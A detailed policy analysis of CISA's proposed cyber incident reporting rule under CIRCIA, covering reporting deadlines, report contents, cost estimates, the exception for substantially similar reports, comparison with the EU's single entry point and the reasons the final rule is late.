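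The first three harms must be reported regardless of the attackers' method. Congress had told CISA to consider how sophisticated or novel an attack was, but the agency decided that this should not affect the duty to report. CISA wants to warn other organizations if a crude old technique starts working again, and a victim may not know how advanced an attack was when the report is due. CISA also rejected requests to limit reporting to critical systems, partly because companies would then have to decide in advance which of their systems were critical.

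Some events fall outside the definition even if they cause damage. A company does not have to report an outage caused by security testers it hired, a contractor's honest mistake while working on its systems, or lawful government activity such as a police search under a warrant. A company that shuts down its own systems to contain an attack must still report, so Colonial Pipeline's decision to close its pipeline in 2021 would not have exempted it.

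The theft of a frontier model's weights would probably count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, since CISA lists the deliberate theft of sensitive data among its examples. If a model gave a user dangerous instructions, its developer would have nothing to report under CIRCIA, because nobody would have jeopardized an information system or its data "without lawful authority", as the definition of a cyber incident requires.

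### The 72-hour and 24-hour clocks

The 72-hour clock starts when staff reasonably believe that a covered cyber incident has occurred, even if they do not yet know its cause. Suppose a water utility's control system fails on Monday at 10:00 and treatment stops. Engineers first blame a faulty software update, but at 16:00 they find an unexplained login. They now have good reason to think that an intruder caused the failure, so the report is due on Thursday at 16:00, even if investigators need another two weeks to confirm the break-in. If the engineers had instead established that the update caused the failure, the utility would not have had to report it.

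CISA decided against letting companies wait for confirmation because its warnings would then reach other potential victims too late. CIRCIA also bars CISA from requiring an incident report before the 72 hours are up, so it cannot match the 36-hour deadline for banks or the 24-hour deadline for pipelines. Those industries can have a single deadline only if the other agencies move to 72 hours or Congress amends CIRCIA.

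The 24-hour deadline for reporting ransom payments applies even if the attack itself is not reportable. A company that pays criminals to keep them from shutting down its network must report the payment, although it has suffered no substantial incident. If an insurer or professional negotiator makes the payment, the victim must still report it, and whoever paid must tell the victim about that duty.

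A company that pays only to keep stolen data from being published would owe no payment report, because CISA's definition of a ransomware attack includes threats to disrupt a system but leaves out threats only to publish stolen data. The company might still have to report the theft. CISA notes that a theft too small to count as substantial could become reportable once the thieves make a credible threat to leak the data.

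A victim that pays within the first 72 hours can report the attack and the payment together. The New York bank that found a ransom note on Monday at 9:00 and paid on Wednesday at 15:00 could send CISA one joint report by Thursday at 9:00. This would reduce the bank's early notices from five to four, but the payment would have to be reported six hours earlier than in a separate report. If the bank had paid on Monday at noon, a separate payment report would be due on Tuesday at noon, but a joint report would not be due until Thursday at 9:00.

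After the first report, the organization must send updates until it tells CISA that the incident is over and that it has fully dealt with the effects. It must report any later ransom payment within 24 hours and substantial new or different information "promptly", with no set number of hours. A law firm, insurer or security company may file any of these reports for the organization, but the organization remains responsible if a report is late.

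### Report contents and records

In the U.S. Code, Congress listed the basic information that a victim must include in an incident report, where it is applicable and available. The victim must identify itself and describe the affected systems, the estimated dates of the incident, the effect on its operations, the weaknesses the attackers exploited and the defenses it had in place. It must also describe the attackers' methods, the kinds of data they reached and anything that might identify the attackers.

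CISA kept that condition but asked for much more. Its proposed report would cover the physical location of affected systems, the timing of their communications with other systems and the direct economic impact. The victim would also have to assess how well its response had worked, name any law enforcement agency involved and provide samples of malicious software if it had them. Finally, it would have to provide any other information requested on the online form, which would apparently let CISA add questions without amending the regulation.

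CISA's legal basis looks weaker for some of the extra questions it would ask about ransom payments. Under CIRCIA, the contents of an incident report "shall include" the listed facts, which leaves room for others. For a payment report, the contents "shall be" the listed facts, which reads more like a complete list. That list includes the date, amount, demand and payment instructions. CISA would also ask whether the criminals returned the data or supplied a working decryption tool. The answers would help future victims decide whether to pay, but a company could argue that Congress did not authorize the question.

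Congress wanted the online form to be "concise" and "user-friendly", but it exempted CIRCIA from the main review steps of the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which the White House budget office checks whether an agency needs the information it plans to collect. That check could have pressured CISA to drop questions.

Victims would also have to keep their evidence for at least two years after their last required report. The evidence includes messages exchanged with the attackers, system logs, copies of computer memory, payment records and any investigator's report. They would not have to create records they did not already have. A company that reported to another agency under CIRCIA's exception for similar reports would still have to preserve the same material. Storing two years of evidence could easily cost a company with large networks more than filling in the form.

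### CISA's estimates

CISA expected the 316,244 entities covered by its proposed rule to submit 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033. It estimated the total cost over that period at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay $1.4 billion and the federal government $1.2 billion. With future costs discounted at 2 percent a year, the total cost is equivalent to $244.6 million annually.

The 11-year period begins in 2023 because CISA was already spending money on the program, but no company would report until a final rule took effect. If reporting had started in 2026, the total would come to about 26,000 reports a year, or roughly 70 a day, and the average covered entity would file one report every 12 years. Its share of the industry cost over the whole period would be about $4,400, although a large company with frequent incidents would pay far more than a small water system that never has one.

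CISA counted the organizations covered by each of its criteria and then estimated costs. Industry's largest cost is initially reading and understanding the rule, followed by keeping records and then reporting. The estimates also include help desk calls and enforcement. The government's costs cover the staff and technology needed to receive, analyze and share reports.

If CISA's ranking of the costs is right, covering fewer organizations would save more money than shortening the form, because every covered entity would have to learn the rule, including the many that might never suffer a substantial incident. The agency described the benefits, such as earlier warnings and better software, in qualitative terms, so its headline figures do not show how many attacks the reports would have to prevent to justify the cost.

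### Objections and CISA's reasons for breadth

Companies and other organizations submitted hundreds of comments on the proposal. According to *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, the main complaints about its scope were that it covered too many companies, would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, and demanded too much sensitive information from victims.

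Many critics thought the duty should apply only to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA had already rejected this reading when it published the proposal. The 2013 directive both defines critical infrastructure and lists the sectors, and Congress chose to cite the sectors. CISA also argued that it needed many reports to detect trends and issue warnings. The number of reports depends on how many organizations must report and how many of their incidents count. Since the statute had limited which incidents count, CISA used its greater freedom over which organizations must report to increase the number.

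CISA defended the size test on several grounds. An attack on a national drugstore chain is likely to harm more people than one on a family pharmacy. Large companies probably own a disproportionate share of critical infrastructure, and they are better able to notice an intrusion and report it while they respond. It also cited Verizon's annual studies of security incidents to show that attackers favor large targets. Organizations with more than 1,000 employees suffered 23.5 percent of incidents in one study and 41 percent in the next, although they make up about 0.1 percent of American companies.

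The Verizon figures support the general point but are too unstable to quantify it. They include only incidents in which Verizon knew the victim's size, and the share nearly doubled from one study to the next. Even if attackers favor large companies, that does not make every large company important to national security. CISA accepted that size alone does not indicate how critical an organization is. Before CISA wrote its proposal, the Information Technology-ISAC, an information-sharing group for technology companies, suggested looking instead at the products and services a company provides to critical infrastructure. That test would identify critical companies more accurately, but companies would find it much harder to apply than an employee count or revenue figure.

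The concern that minor reports will flood CISA is harder to judge. Seventy reports a day seems manageable for a national agency with a budget for the task, but that figure depends on companies reporting only what they must. Words such as "substantial" and "extended" are imprecise, and CISA encourages unsure organizations to report anyway or to call and ask. A cautious lawyer might well advise reporting every doubtful case. CISA would then receive many more reports than it planned for, and the urgent ones would be harder to find.

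Companies also object to providing so much detail while they are still fighting an attack. CISA answers that a first report need contain only what the victim knows at the time, and that the rest can follow in an update. This makes the deadline easier to meet but does not reduce the work. Under the proposal, any required fact missing from the first report counts as substantial new information once the victim learns it. The victim must then send it promptly, so a small utility could be answering CISA's questions for weeks.

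### What the June 2026 town halls suggested

CISA held a series of online public meetings on the proposal in June 2026. It had asked in advance for "specific and actionable" suggestions, including whether to change or drop the size test, which incidents to exclude, how to improve the contents of reports, and how to treat open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The agency had warned that its officials could not discuss their internal deliberations or promise particular outcomes, so the meetings offer only clues to the final rule.

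Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), lawyers at Covington & Burling, report in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that numerous speakers at the town halls wanted a narrower definition of a covered entity and many wanted CISA to abolish the size test. Officials did not agree to either change, but they repeatedly asked for more precise criteria for each sector. The lawyers read these requests as a sign that CISA may be considering limited technical adjustments. The meetings did not settle whether the rule would apply to foreign companies or infrastructure outside the United States.

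Abolishing the size test would matter most in the sectors the activity list leaves out. Most large food producers, hotel chains and retailers would no longer have to report. CISA could still cover some of them by adding activities to the list. It would then have to decide which kinds of food production or retailing the country could not do without, a judgment it can avoid by using the size test.

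Several speakers discussing the definition of an incident repeated the warning that CISA would receive too many reports of little value. Officials again asked for exact wording and objective criteria. A threshold such as a minimum number of hours offline would be easier to apply than "extended period", but the right number for a hospital would be far too low for a furniture manufacturer. CISA could set different numbers for different sectors, but that would make the rule longer and more complicated.

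The officials seemed more open to shortening the report. Some speakers pointed out that CISA would gather descriptions of many companies' networks, defenses and unrepaired weaknesses in one place, where a successful intruder could find them all. Fein and colleagues write that CISA acknowledged the danger and was willing to hear more about how to reduce what the reports contain. They think the agency may accept less detail in return for speed. But Mascellino reported that in November 2026, while the final rule was at the White House, CISA expanded its existing incident reporting form to collect more detail based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques.

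The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* describes the White House review as a last chance for companies to lobby for changes. Fein and colleagues still expect the requirements to stay largely the same. CISA chose the size test, the activity list and the additional questions, so it could still change them. The 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines and the minimum kinds of harm will remain unless Congress amends the law.

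## How one report can serve several agencies

CIRCIA's main tool for harmonizing reporting is the exception for *substantially similar reports*, which lets a company skip its report to CISA if another federal agency already requires much the same information on much the same timetable. The conditions are strict, and a company cannot meet all of them on its own.

Under the exception, a report to the Pentagon can replace a report to CISA, but not the reverse, because the Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, leaves every federal agency's existing authority over cybersecurity intact. The exception can therefore cancel only the duty that CIRCIA itself creates. For the New York bank that found a ransom note, it could at best reduce the five early notices to three, the number the bank sends today.

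### The conditions

In its proposed rule, CISA interprets the statute as setting five conditions. The company must have a legal duty to make the other report. That report must contain substantially similar information, and it must reach CISA within a substantially similar time. The agency that receives it must have signed an agreement with CISA, and the two agencies must have a working mechanism for sharing reports.

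The legal duty to report can come from a statute, a regulation or a contract. A voluntary report does not count, so Colonial Pipeline's call to the FBI in 2021 would not have excused it from reporting to CISA, no matter how much information it gave the FBI.

CISA proposed to decide case by case what counts as "substantially similar information" rather than define the term. It would compare the other agency's questions with the fields on its own form and ask whether the answers are "functionally equivalent", meaning that they serve the same use, give the same insights and allow the same analysis. The two forms need not look alike. This flexibility helps agencies that developed their forms separately, but it leaves companies unable to tell from the regulation alone whether their existing reports will qualify.

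In 2024 the credit unions' trade group argued in NAFCU's *Regulatory Comment CISA Cyber Incident Reporting* that CISA wanted more forensic detail and more follow-up than the credit union regulator does, and that this difference could complicate use of the exception. The group had an interest in a shorter form, but its point follows from CISA's own test, because the other agency's report has to cover each question CISA adds. Speakers at the June 2026 town halls asked CISA to shorten its form, which would in effect also widen the exception.

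This problem is worse for banks, because the phone call or email that satisfies their federal regulators may contain almost none of the information CISA wants.

The time condition is stricter than the word "similar" suggests. CISA must receive the report by the moment at which the company would have had to file it directly. For a cyber incident, three periods therefore have to fit into 72 hours:

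- the gap between the company's reasonable belief and the event that starts the other agency's clock;
- the length of that clock;
- the time the other agency takes to forward the report.

CISA gives the example of a rule that requires a report within 36 hours of discovery, which leaves the other agency 36 hours to pass it on. A rule with a 72-hour deadline leaves no time for that, so CISA would accept it only if CISA received the report at the same time as the other agency. The table applies the test to some of the federal duties described earlier.

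| Who reports | Clock | Trigger | Left of CISA's 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant operators | 1 to 8 hours | Discovery | 64 to 71 hours |
| Pipeline operators | 24 hours | Identifying the incident | 48 hours |
| Banks | 36 hours | Determining that a serious incident has occurred | 36 hours |
| Defense contractors | 72 hours | Discovery | None |
| Credit unions | 72 hours | Reasonable belief | None |
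| Listed companies | Four business days | Determining that the incident is material | Already late |
| Hospitals and health insurers, for large data breaches | 60 days | Discovery | Already late |

Under CISA's reading, an agency that adopts the Council's model deadline exactly has no time left to forward reports to CISA, so its reports are harder to substitute for CIRCIA reports than those of an agency with a shorter deadline.

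A short deadline does not guarantee that a report reaches CISA on time either, because the clock may start late. CISA warns that a rule requiring a report within 24 hours of "confirmation" could be slower in practice than its own 72-hour rule, which starts at reasonable belief, because confirmation can come days or weeks later. The banks' 36-hour clock starts at a determination, so it could also start late. If their regulator took a full day to forward a report, a bank that used all 36 hours would have to make its determination within 12 hours of reasonable belief for the report to reach CISA on time.

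Companies could object that "substantially similar" does not normally mean "identical". A report that reaches CISA after 80 hours is arguably similar in timing to one that arrives after 72. CISA relies on a separate provision that requires agreements between agencies to ensure reports arrive in time to meet CIRCIA's "overall timeline". That provision supports the strict reading, though that reading gives the word "substantially" little meaning.

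Ransom payments are even harder, because CISA must learn of a payment within 24 hours. If another agency took a day to forward the victim's report, the victim would have no time to write it. That agency's rule would also have to require a report of the payment, not only of the attack.

A company that can skip its first report to CISA would still have to send CISA every update, unless the agreement between the agencies specifically includes updates. The statute requires updates to be sent "promptly", which CISA, in explaining the exception, takes to mean within 24 hours of the event that makes an update necessary.

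### A defense contractor's report

Defense contractors look like the best candidates for the exception. According to *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), about 72,000 contractors and subcontractors that already report to the Pentagon would also have to report to CISA, and they are the largest group covered by CISA's activity test. A single agreement with the Pentagon could therefore help more than a fifth of all covered entities.

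Suppose a company that makes aircraft parts finds on Monday at 9:00 that an intruder has copied sensitive defense data from its network. The evidence is clear, so both 72-hour periods start immediately, and the reports to CISA and the Pentagon are due on Thursday at 9:00. The company's contract requires it to report to the Pentagon, which meets the condition that the report be legally required. Assume also that CISA finds the Pentagon's questions functionally equivalent to its own.

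The company files with the Pentagon on Wednesday at 9:00. Even if the Pentagon takes a full day to forward the report, CISA has it by Thursday at 9:00, just meeting the deadline. The company still does not qualify, because CISA looks at what the Pentagon's rule requires, not how quickly one contractor filed, and the rule would have let the company wait until Thursday. To pass, the Pentagon would need a system that copied each report to CISA on arrival.

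Even with such a system, the agencies would need a signed agreement. If CISA has not listed one with the Pentagon, the contractor must fill in CISA's form as well. CISA would then have two accounts of the same theft, one from the company and one from the Pentagon.

The exception could also fail if an attack affected systems that only one agency's rule covers. The Pentagon's contract clause protects controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive government data that is not secret. If an attack stopped the company's payroll system but touched no such data, the company might not have to report it to the Pentagon. It would still have to report a serious payroll outage to CISA, because CIRCIA covers all of a company's systems. Staff would therefore have to know both sets of rules even if the agencies had signed an agreement.

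Transport companies may find it easier to file a single report. Pipeline operators, airports and airlines already send their reports to CISA under Transportation Security Administration requirements, so no agency has to forward them. CISA expects little duplication there and says it will use the exception only if it needs a formal basis for accepting one report. Ship and port operators face two separate duties, and CISA and the Coast Guard have committed only to "exploring" the exception or some other way to combine them. Water systems had no federal cyber reporting duty when CISA published its proposal, so they had no other report to substitute.

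### The missing agreements

No signed agreement appears to be public. CISA has promised to list each agreement on a website, with the full text where practicable, and has said that the exception does not apply to agencies that aren't listed. By June 2026 officials had given few details of their progress, according to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026).

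Fein and colleagues point out that CISA did not name any existing requirement that would qualify as "substantially similar" when it published its proposal. *CISA announces town halls to gather input on CIRCIA proposed rule*, a post on their firm's blog, Inside Privacy, interpreted the proposal as suggesting that none was likely to qualify, but described the announcement of the town halls as a possible change of direction. After the meetings, the firm's lawyers were more cautious, saying that CISA had agreed to coordinate with other agencies but had not committed to revisiting the standard.

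The lack of agreements may be due to the unfinished rule. CISA intends to compare other agencies' questions with the fields on its CIRCIA form, and it cannot settle those fields until it settles the rule. An agency that signed now would be agreeing to match a form that might change. Under the statute, however, the exception takes effect only when an agreement and a sharing mechanism are in place, while the duty to report takes effect on dates that CISA chooses. If those dates come before the agreements are ready, companies will have to file twice in the meantime. CISA could avoid this by delaying the duty for industries whose regulators are close to signing.

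CISA could also reconsider an agreement whenever the other agency changed its rule, and could end one by posting a notice on the website. Each company would have to check that an agreement covered both its business and the report it wanted to skip. A large bank can assign a lawyer to track the agreements, but a rural hospital in the middle of an attack may find it safer to file both reports.

The White House has promised that CIRCIA's rule will fit better with existing reporting requirements. In March 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted incident reporting that "makes sense to industry" and was "not overly burdensome", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). In September, days before CISA sent the final rule for review, he said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it to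 existing requirements. Federal News Network put the claim more strongly in its headline, which had Cairncross saying that CIRCIA "will harmonize" reporting.

His statement is evidence of effort, and it came after the town halls, so CISA may have made progress since then. But CISA cannot sign an agreement on another agency's behalf, and its regulation cannot fix the mismatch in deadlines with the rules companies complain about most. Speakers at the town halls asked for alignment with the SEC's disclosure rule and federal health privacy law, which both allow far more than 72 hours. Even if CISA cut its form to a single page, reports under those rules would still arrive too late for CIRCIA. Either the other agencies would have to shorten their deadlines or Congress would have to extend CIRCIA's.

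On October 6, 2026, while the text of the final rule was still unpublished, the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* listed harmonization first among the issues that companies might raise with the White House.

### Passing reports between agencies

Congress also requires any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident to pass it to CISA within 24 hours, or sooner if the two have agreed on a shorter period. Under the U.S. Code, this duty covers independent agencies and overrides any other law that would forbid the sharing. CISA must follow the first agency's confidentiality rules where they are stricter than its own.

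This duty is much broader than the exception because it applies even if the company is not a covered entity and did not have to report. If it had been in force in 2021, the FBI would have had a day to send CISA any report it received from Colonial Pipeline, and CISA would not have had to rely on the bureau's goodwill. But the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, so the rule's delay has also postponed an improvement that would cost companies nothing.

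When one agency forwards a company's report to another, the company is not excused from reporting to the second agency. Unless the exception applies, the company can be required to send the same information again, even if the government already has everything it needs.

If agencies forwarded the reports they received and victims filed no second report, CISA would get only what the first agency had asked for, when it had asked for it. That might be enough for a quick warning, since even a brief notice from a bank regulator would alert CISA to an attack under way. But a phone call to a bank regulator would reach CISA only as a note of the call, and a listed company's disclosure might arrive a week after the attack and describe its financial effects, with little about the intruders' methods. CISA would have to go back to the victims for more information before it could compare many attacks.

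CISA must also make each report it receives available within 24 hours to the agency responsible for the victim's sector and to other appropriate federal agencies. The president or a designee decides which agencies qualify and may set a specific time for sharing. A banking regulator might therefore read a bank's CISA report within a day, but it could still require the bank to file a separate report.

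CISA was more generous in deciding when several victims can share one report. A parent company and its subsidiaries could file together, as could a county government and its school district if one attack hit them both. If one company owns a hospital and another runs it, a single report from either would be enough. Customers connected only by a shared cloud provider would each be responsible for a report, although they could authorize the provider to file for them. These rules could save a large corporate group a lot of work, but only on the reports it sends to CISA.

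### Forms, portals and deemed compliance

People who call for "one report" can mean three different reforms, and each removes a different part of the work.

With a shared form, the company answers one set of questions but still has to send each agency a copy. Federal agencies have made little use of shared forms. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) quotes the government's count of 13 forms and 10 websites for incident reports, with only three of 22 agencies accepting another agency's form.

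With a shared portal, which the Council proposed studying, the company submits its information once and the software sends it to each recipient. A portal saves the most time when the agencies also agree on what to ask. If it leads to 13 different forms, it mostly saves the company from finding out where to send them. A portal also doesn't change any legal duties, so the company still has to work out which agencies require a report of the attack before submitting one.

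Only deemed compliance removes a reporting duty. CIRCIA uses it without a shared form or portal, which creates a problem for the defense contractor: the Pentagon's 72-hour rule fails the time condition only because forwarding a report between agencies takes time. A portal that delivered the report to both agencies at once would solve this. Agencies would still have to agree on what reports must contain, but they would no longer have to shorten their deadlines to allow for forwarding.

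In August 2024 CISA moved its incident form to a new portal where users can save a draft, update a report, search past reports and share them with colleagues or clients. These features help a victim work with its lawyers and security contractors, but the portal is not shared with other agencies, and using it does not satisfy any duty to report to them.

The expanded form that CISA announced on November 9, 2026 uses MITRE ATT&CK terms and includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, hacking techniques, an insider or social engineering (tricking people into giving attackers access). CISA says better data will help it recognize when separate incidents are part of one campaign. Use of the form is generally voluntary for now outside the federal government, according to Mascellino.

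It is unclear whether the new form is connected to CIRCIA. Mascellino notes that in its announcement, CISA did not mention the Act or say whether companies would use the form under the final rule. In a 2025 notice about an earlier revision, CISA described the form as distinct from CIRCIA reports and said it would not replace them, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. If that is still the plan, CISA will run two incident forms. If CISA instead adds the new questions to its CIRCIA form, other agencies' reports will have to cover more questions to match it.

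Healey thinks that reforms of this kind should start with the decisions and actions each report is supposed to support, because those determine both the deadline and the questions. He says harmonization will never succeed until governments know what they are. "Never" is probably too strong, since the electric industry already uses one form for two reporting regimes. But CISA's own test supports his argument about content. The test is whether another agency's data "enables the same analysis", and CISA cannot apply it until both agencies have decided what analysis they intend to do.

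### Why state duties remain

Because the exception covers only reports to other federal agencies, the New York bank would still have to report to both CISA and the state, even if the two reports were identical. CISA's duty to share reports also extends only to federal agencies, so the state regulator might not see the federal report.

Even if CISA built a better portal and New York connected to it, the bank would still have to report separately to the state, because that duty comes from state law. New York could end the duplication by accepting a federal report in place of its own, an option that some state AI laws also leave open. Otherwise, Congress would have to preempt the state rule, which CIRCIA's reporting provisions do not do.

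### The EU's single entry point

The European Union has started with the portal. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would build and run it. A company would submit its information once, and the system would route it to the authorities entitled to receive it under each law.

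The proposal covers reports under five laws:

| Law | Events that companies report |
|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Significant cyber incidents in essential and important services |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Breaches of personal data |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Major technology failures and attacks at financial companies |
| eIDAS Regulation | Security breaches at providers of electronic identification and related services |
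| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Disruptions of essential services, including physical ones |

The entry point would leave most reporting duties unchanged. Under NIS2, a company must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A financial company must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The Commission proposed one substantial change, to the GDPR. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the data protection authority, and would have to notify it only of breaches likely to create a high risk for the people affected. This would reduce the number of reports, but the GDPR's deadline would no longer match the 72 hours in NIS2.

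A European bank that lost customer data in a ransomware attack would therefore use one website but still have at least two deadlines to meet. CIRCIA's exception would in principle go further by removing a report altogether. But the European design does not depend on a separate agreement with each agency, and EU legislation can bind the national authorities that receive the reports, whereas CISA has no power over a regulator in New York. The drawback of the European design is that a single site would handle sensitive reports from companies across the EU, so an attack on it could expose many victims or cut off their reporting channel.

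The Commission's list does not include the AI Act, so a developer whose model caused a serious incident would report it separately, even if the same event was also a data breach reported through the entry point. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, must agree on the Commission's text before it becomes law, and they can add laws to the list or remove them as they negotiate.

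## Why the final rule is late

The duty to report to CISA, the exception for similar reports and the duty on federal agencies to share reports cannot take effect without CISA's final rule. The Act gave CISA 24 months to publish a proposal and another 18 months to issue the final version, so companies would have waited about three and a half years even if CISA had met both deadlines. It missed the first by 20 days and the second by more than a year.

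### From enactment to White House review

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 15, 2022 | President Biden signs CIRCIA |
| September 2022 | CISA asks for early comments, before drafting |
| April 4, 2024 | CISA publishes the proposed rule |
| July 3, 2024 | The comment period ends |
| August 15, 2025 | A federal regulatory agenda moves the target for the final rule to May 2026 |
| October 4, 2025 | The statutory deadline for the final rule passes |
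| February 13, 2026 | CISA announces seven town halls for March and April |
| February 14 to April 30, 2026 | Funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapses, and the town halls do not take place |
| June 15 to 18, 2026 | CISA holds four town halls |
| July 3, 2026 | A new agenda sets a September target |
| October 1, 2026 | CISA sends the final rule to the White House |
| November 10, 2026 | The rule is still pending there |

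CISA consulted widely before it wrote the proposal. Its *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Rulemaking; Town Hall Meetings* (2026) records about 130 responses to an early request for comments and about 730 people at listening sessions. The proposal drew about 300 comments in 90 days. Companies then had to wait almost two years for the town halls, where CISA asked each speaker to keep to three minutes.

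Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported the May 2026 target from an agenda that appeared only briefly on a White House website. The agenda then disappeared for weeks, according to CyberScoop's *CISA pushes final cyber incident reporting rule to May 2026* (2025). Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said he learned of the delay only when the agenda reappeared around the start of September.

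The White House review can take up to 90 days, according to Fein and colleagues, and would then end on December 30, 2026. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the budget office has cleared many final rules within a few weeks, but Mascellino found this rule still pending after 40 days. Once CISA publishes the rule, it normally cannot take effect for at least 30 days. If the review lasts the full 90 days, the duty to report could not begin before late January 2027, and CISA may choose a later date.

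### What companies must report to CISA in the meantime

CIRCIA does not yet require companies to report anything. CISA encourages them to report voluntarily until the rule takes effect, and a federal program can protect their reports from public disclosure.

Some companies must already report incidents to CISA under other rules, such as the pipeline operators, airports and airlines covered by Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requirements. Mascellino overlooks them in writing that only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA for now. Some maritime operators must also notify CISA and the FBI under an older Coast Guard regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a June report for Congress. Reports under the Coast Guard's newer rule, in force since July 2025, go to the National Response Center, a different federal office.

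These duties cover only parts of the transport system. If ransomware stopped a water utility's treatment plant today, the utility would have no duty under CIRCIA to tell CISA, just as it had none in 2021, before the law passed. The law also requires CISA to brief congressional leaders every month on the number of reports and the trends in them, but the first briefing is not due until 60 days after the rule takes effect.

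### The causes of the delay

The U.S. Code leaves CISA to decide which organizations must report and which incidents count. Lauren Boas Hayes ran the CIRCIA program at CISA until January 2025. In *CISA is facing a tight CIRCIA deadline* (CyberScoop, 2025), she wrote that finishing the rule meant making hundreds of policy decisions and revising a 450-page regulation.

This explains why Congress allowed 42 months, but not why CISA needed more, since Congress set the deadlines with that work in mind. The statute made the overrun more damaging because it imposes no reporting duty until CISA finishes the rule. Congress could have provided a fallback, such as a basic reporting duty that would start automatically in October 2025 if CISA had not finished.

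In September 2025, CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, cited the number of comments to explain the delay and said CISA would use the extra time to look for ways to streamline the requirements. Answering 300 comments is a substantial job, particularly when they challenge basic choices such as the size test, but CISA had 15 months to do it after the comment period ended. According to Boas Hayes, staff had worked nights and weekends to analyze the comments and were ready to present the main policy questions to a new director.

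The change of administration in January 2025 better explains the missed October deadline. The Biden administration's spring and fall 2024 regulatory agendas both listed October 4, 2025 as the date for the final rule. Boas Hayes wrote that CISA had said nothing publicly about its progress since January, and thought the work had stopped because the agency had no director to make decisions. Thompson accused the administration of having "burned seven months doing nothing". In May 2025 the new Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, said she would support reopening consultation with industry, but CISA did not announce the town halls until February 2026.

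Neither critic is neutral, since Thompson belongs to the opposing party and Boas Hayes was defending a program she had run. CISA also might not have met the date in the agenda. To leave 90 days for White House review, it would have needed a finished draft by early July 2025, and nothing in Boas Hayes's account suggests that one existed when she left in January. She also said the deadline was always going to be difficult to meet without a confirmed director, and called the new date reasonable.

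Two other Homeland Security rules provide some independent evidence about the delay. The Coast Guard published its final cybersecurity rule on January 17, 2025, three days before the change of administration. TSA proposed a rule for pipelines, railroads and buses in November 2024, and the comment period ended in February 2025. That rule would cover only about 293 operators, compared with 316,244 entities under CIRCIA, but it was also unfinished in June 2026. CIRCIA's breadth therefore cannot fully explain its delay. However, the TSA proposal does more than require reports and would cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years, so it may have met resistance of its own.

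The administration also changed what it wanted from such rules. An executive order told agencies to look for regulations to cut. The Congressional Research Service said this could delay both the CISA and TSA rules, though it was unsure of the effect. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the administration promised to align CIRCIA "with industry preferences to reduce regulatory burden." These instructions gave CISA good reason to reconsider its proposal rather than finish it quickly.

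Staff losses are harder to link to the delay. CISA lost hundreds of employees in 2025, and an industry source in CyberScoop's *Industry's message on CIRCIA* (2026) attributed some of the delay to the cuts. Boas Hayes acknowledged personnel changes in the CIRCIA program but said its core staff remained committed. She was more concerned that CISA had no central division for the work, which made it difficult to keep CIRCIA's funding from going to other programs. A shortage of leaders seems better documented than a lack of staff to draft the rule. Acting directors signed both town hall notices in 2026, and CISA still had an acting director in September.

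Staffing may matter more once reports start to arrive, because CISA will have 24 hours to make each one available to other agencies. In September 2026, CISA was preparing to hire roughly 250 people to rebuild core teams (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). New employees will need time to learn the work, so if the rule takes effect early in 2027, CISA might not have fully rebuilt those teams by then.

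In July 2026, a CISA spokesperson attributed the delay to "multiple funding lapses" that had affected the agency's work on the rule. The Federal Register (2026) confirms that the lapse in Homeland Security funding kept CISA from holding the town halls it had planned. The last session moved from April 2 to June 18, 11 weeks later. But that lapse began four months after the statutory deadline, which the administration had given up on meeting by August 2025.

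CISA might have missed its May 2026 target even without the lapse. After the June town halls, it took 15 weeks to send the rule to the White House. If it had held the meetings as planned and then taken just as long, the rule would have gone to the White House in mid-July, too late for May. CISA might have worked faster without the interruption, but it had announced the meetings so late that the target was already very hard to meet. The original schedule left less than two months to consider what speakers said, revise the rule and get it through White House review.

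### Whether the delay improved the rule

Supporters of the delay argue that a good rule is worth waiting for. Representative Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, backed the later date provided CISA used the time to take in companies' views and carry out what Congress intended. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, also wanted CISA to use the time to bring the rule back to that intent. *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026*, a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that critics thought the proposal defined covered entities much more broadly than Congress had intended.

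Publishing an overbroad rule and narrowing it later would also waste money, because the companies CISA then exempted would already have paid to read and understand the rule.

Removing the size test, the most disputed part of the proposal, would reduce the number of covered entities by only about 10 percent. DWT's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) cites CISA's estimate that just over 30,000 entities would have to report solely because of their size. If CISA dropped the test and changed nothing else, the rule would still cover more than 280,000 entities. To make the rule much smaller, CISA would also have to cut the list of covered activities.

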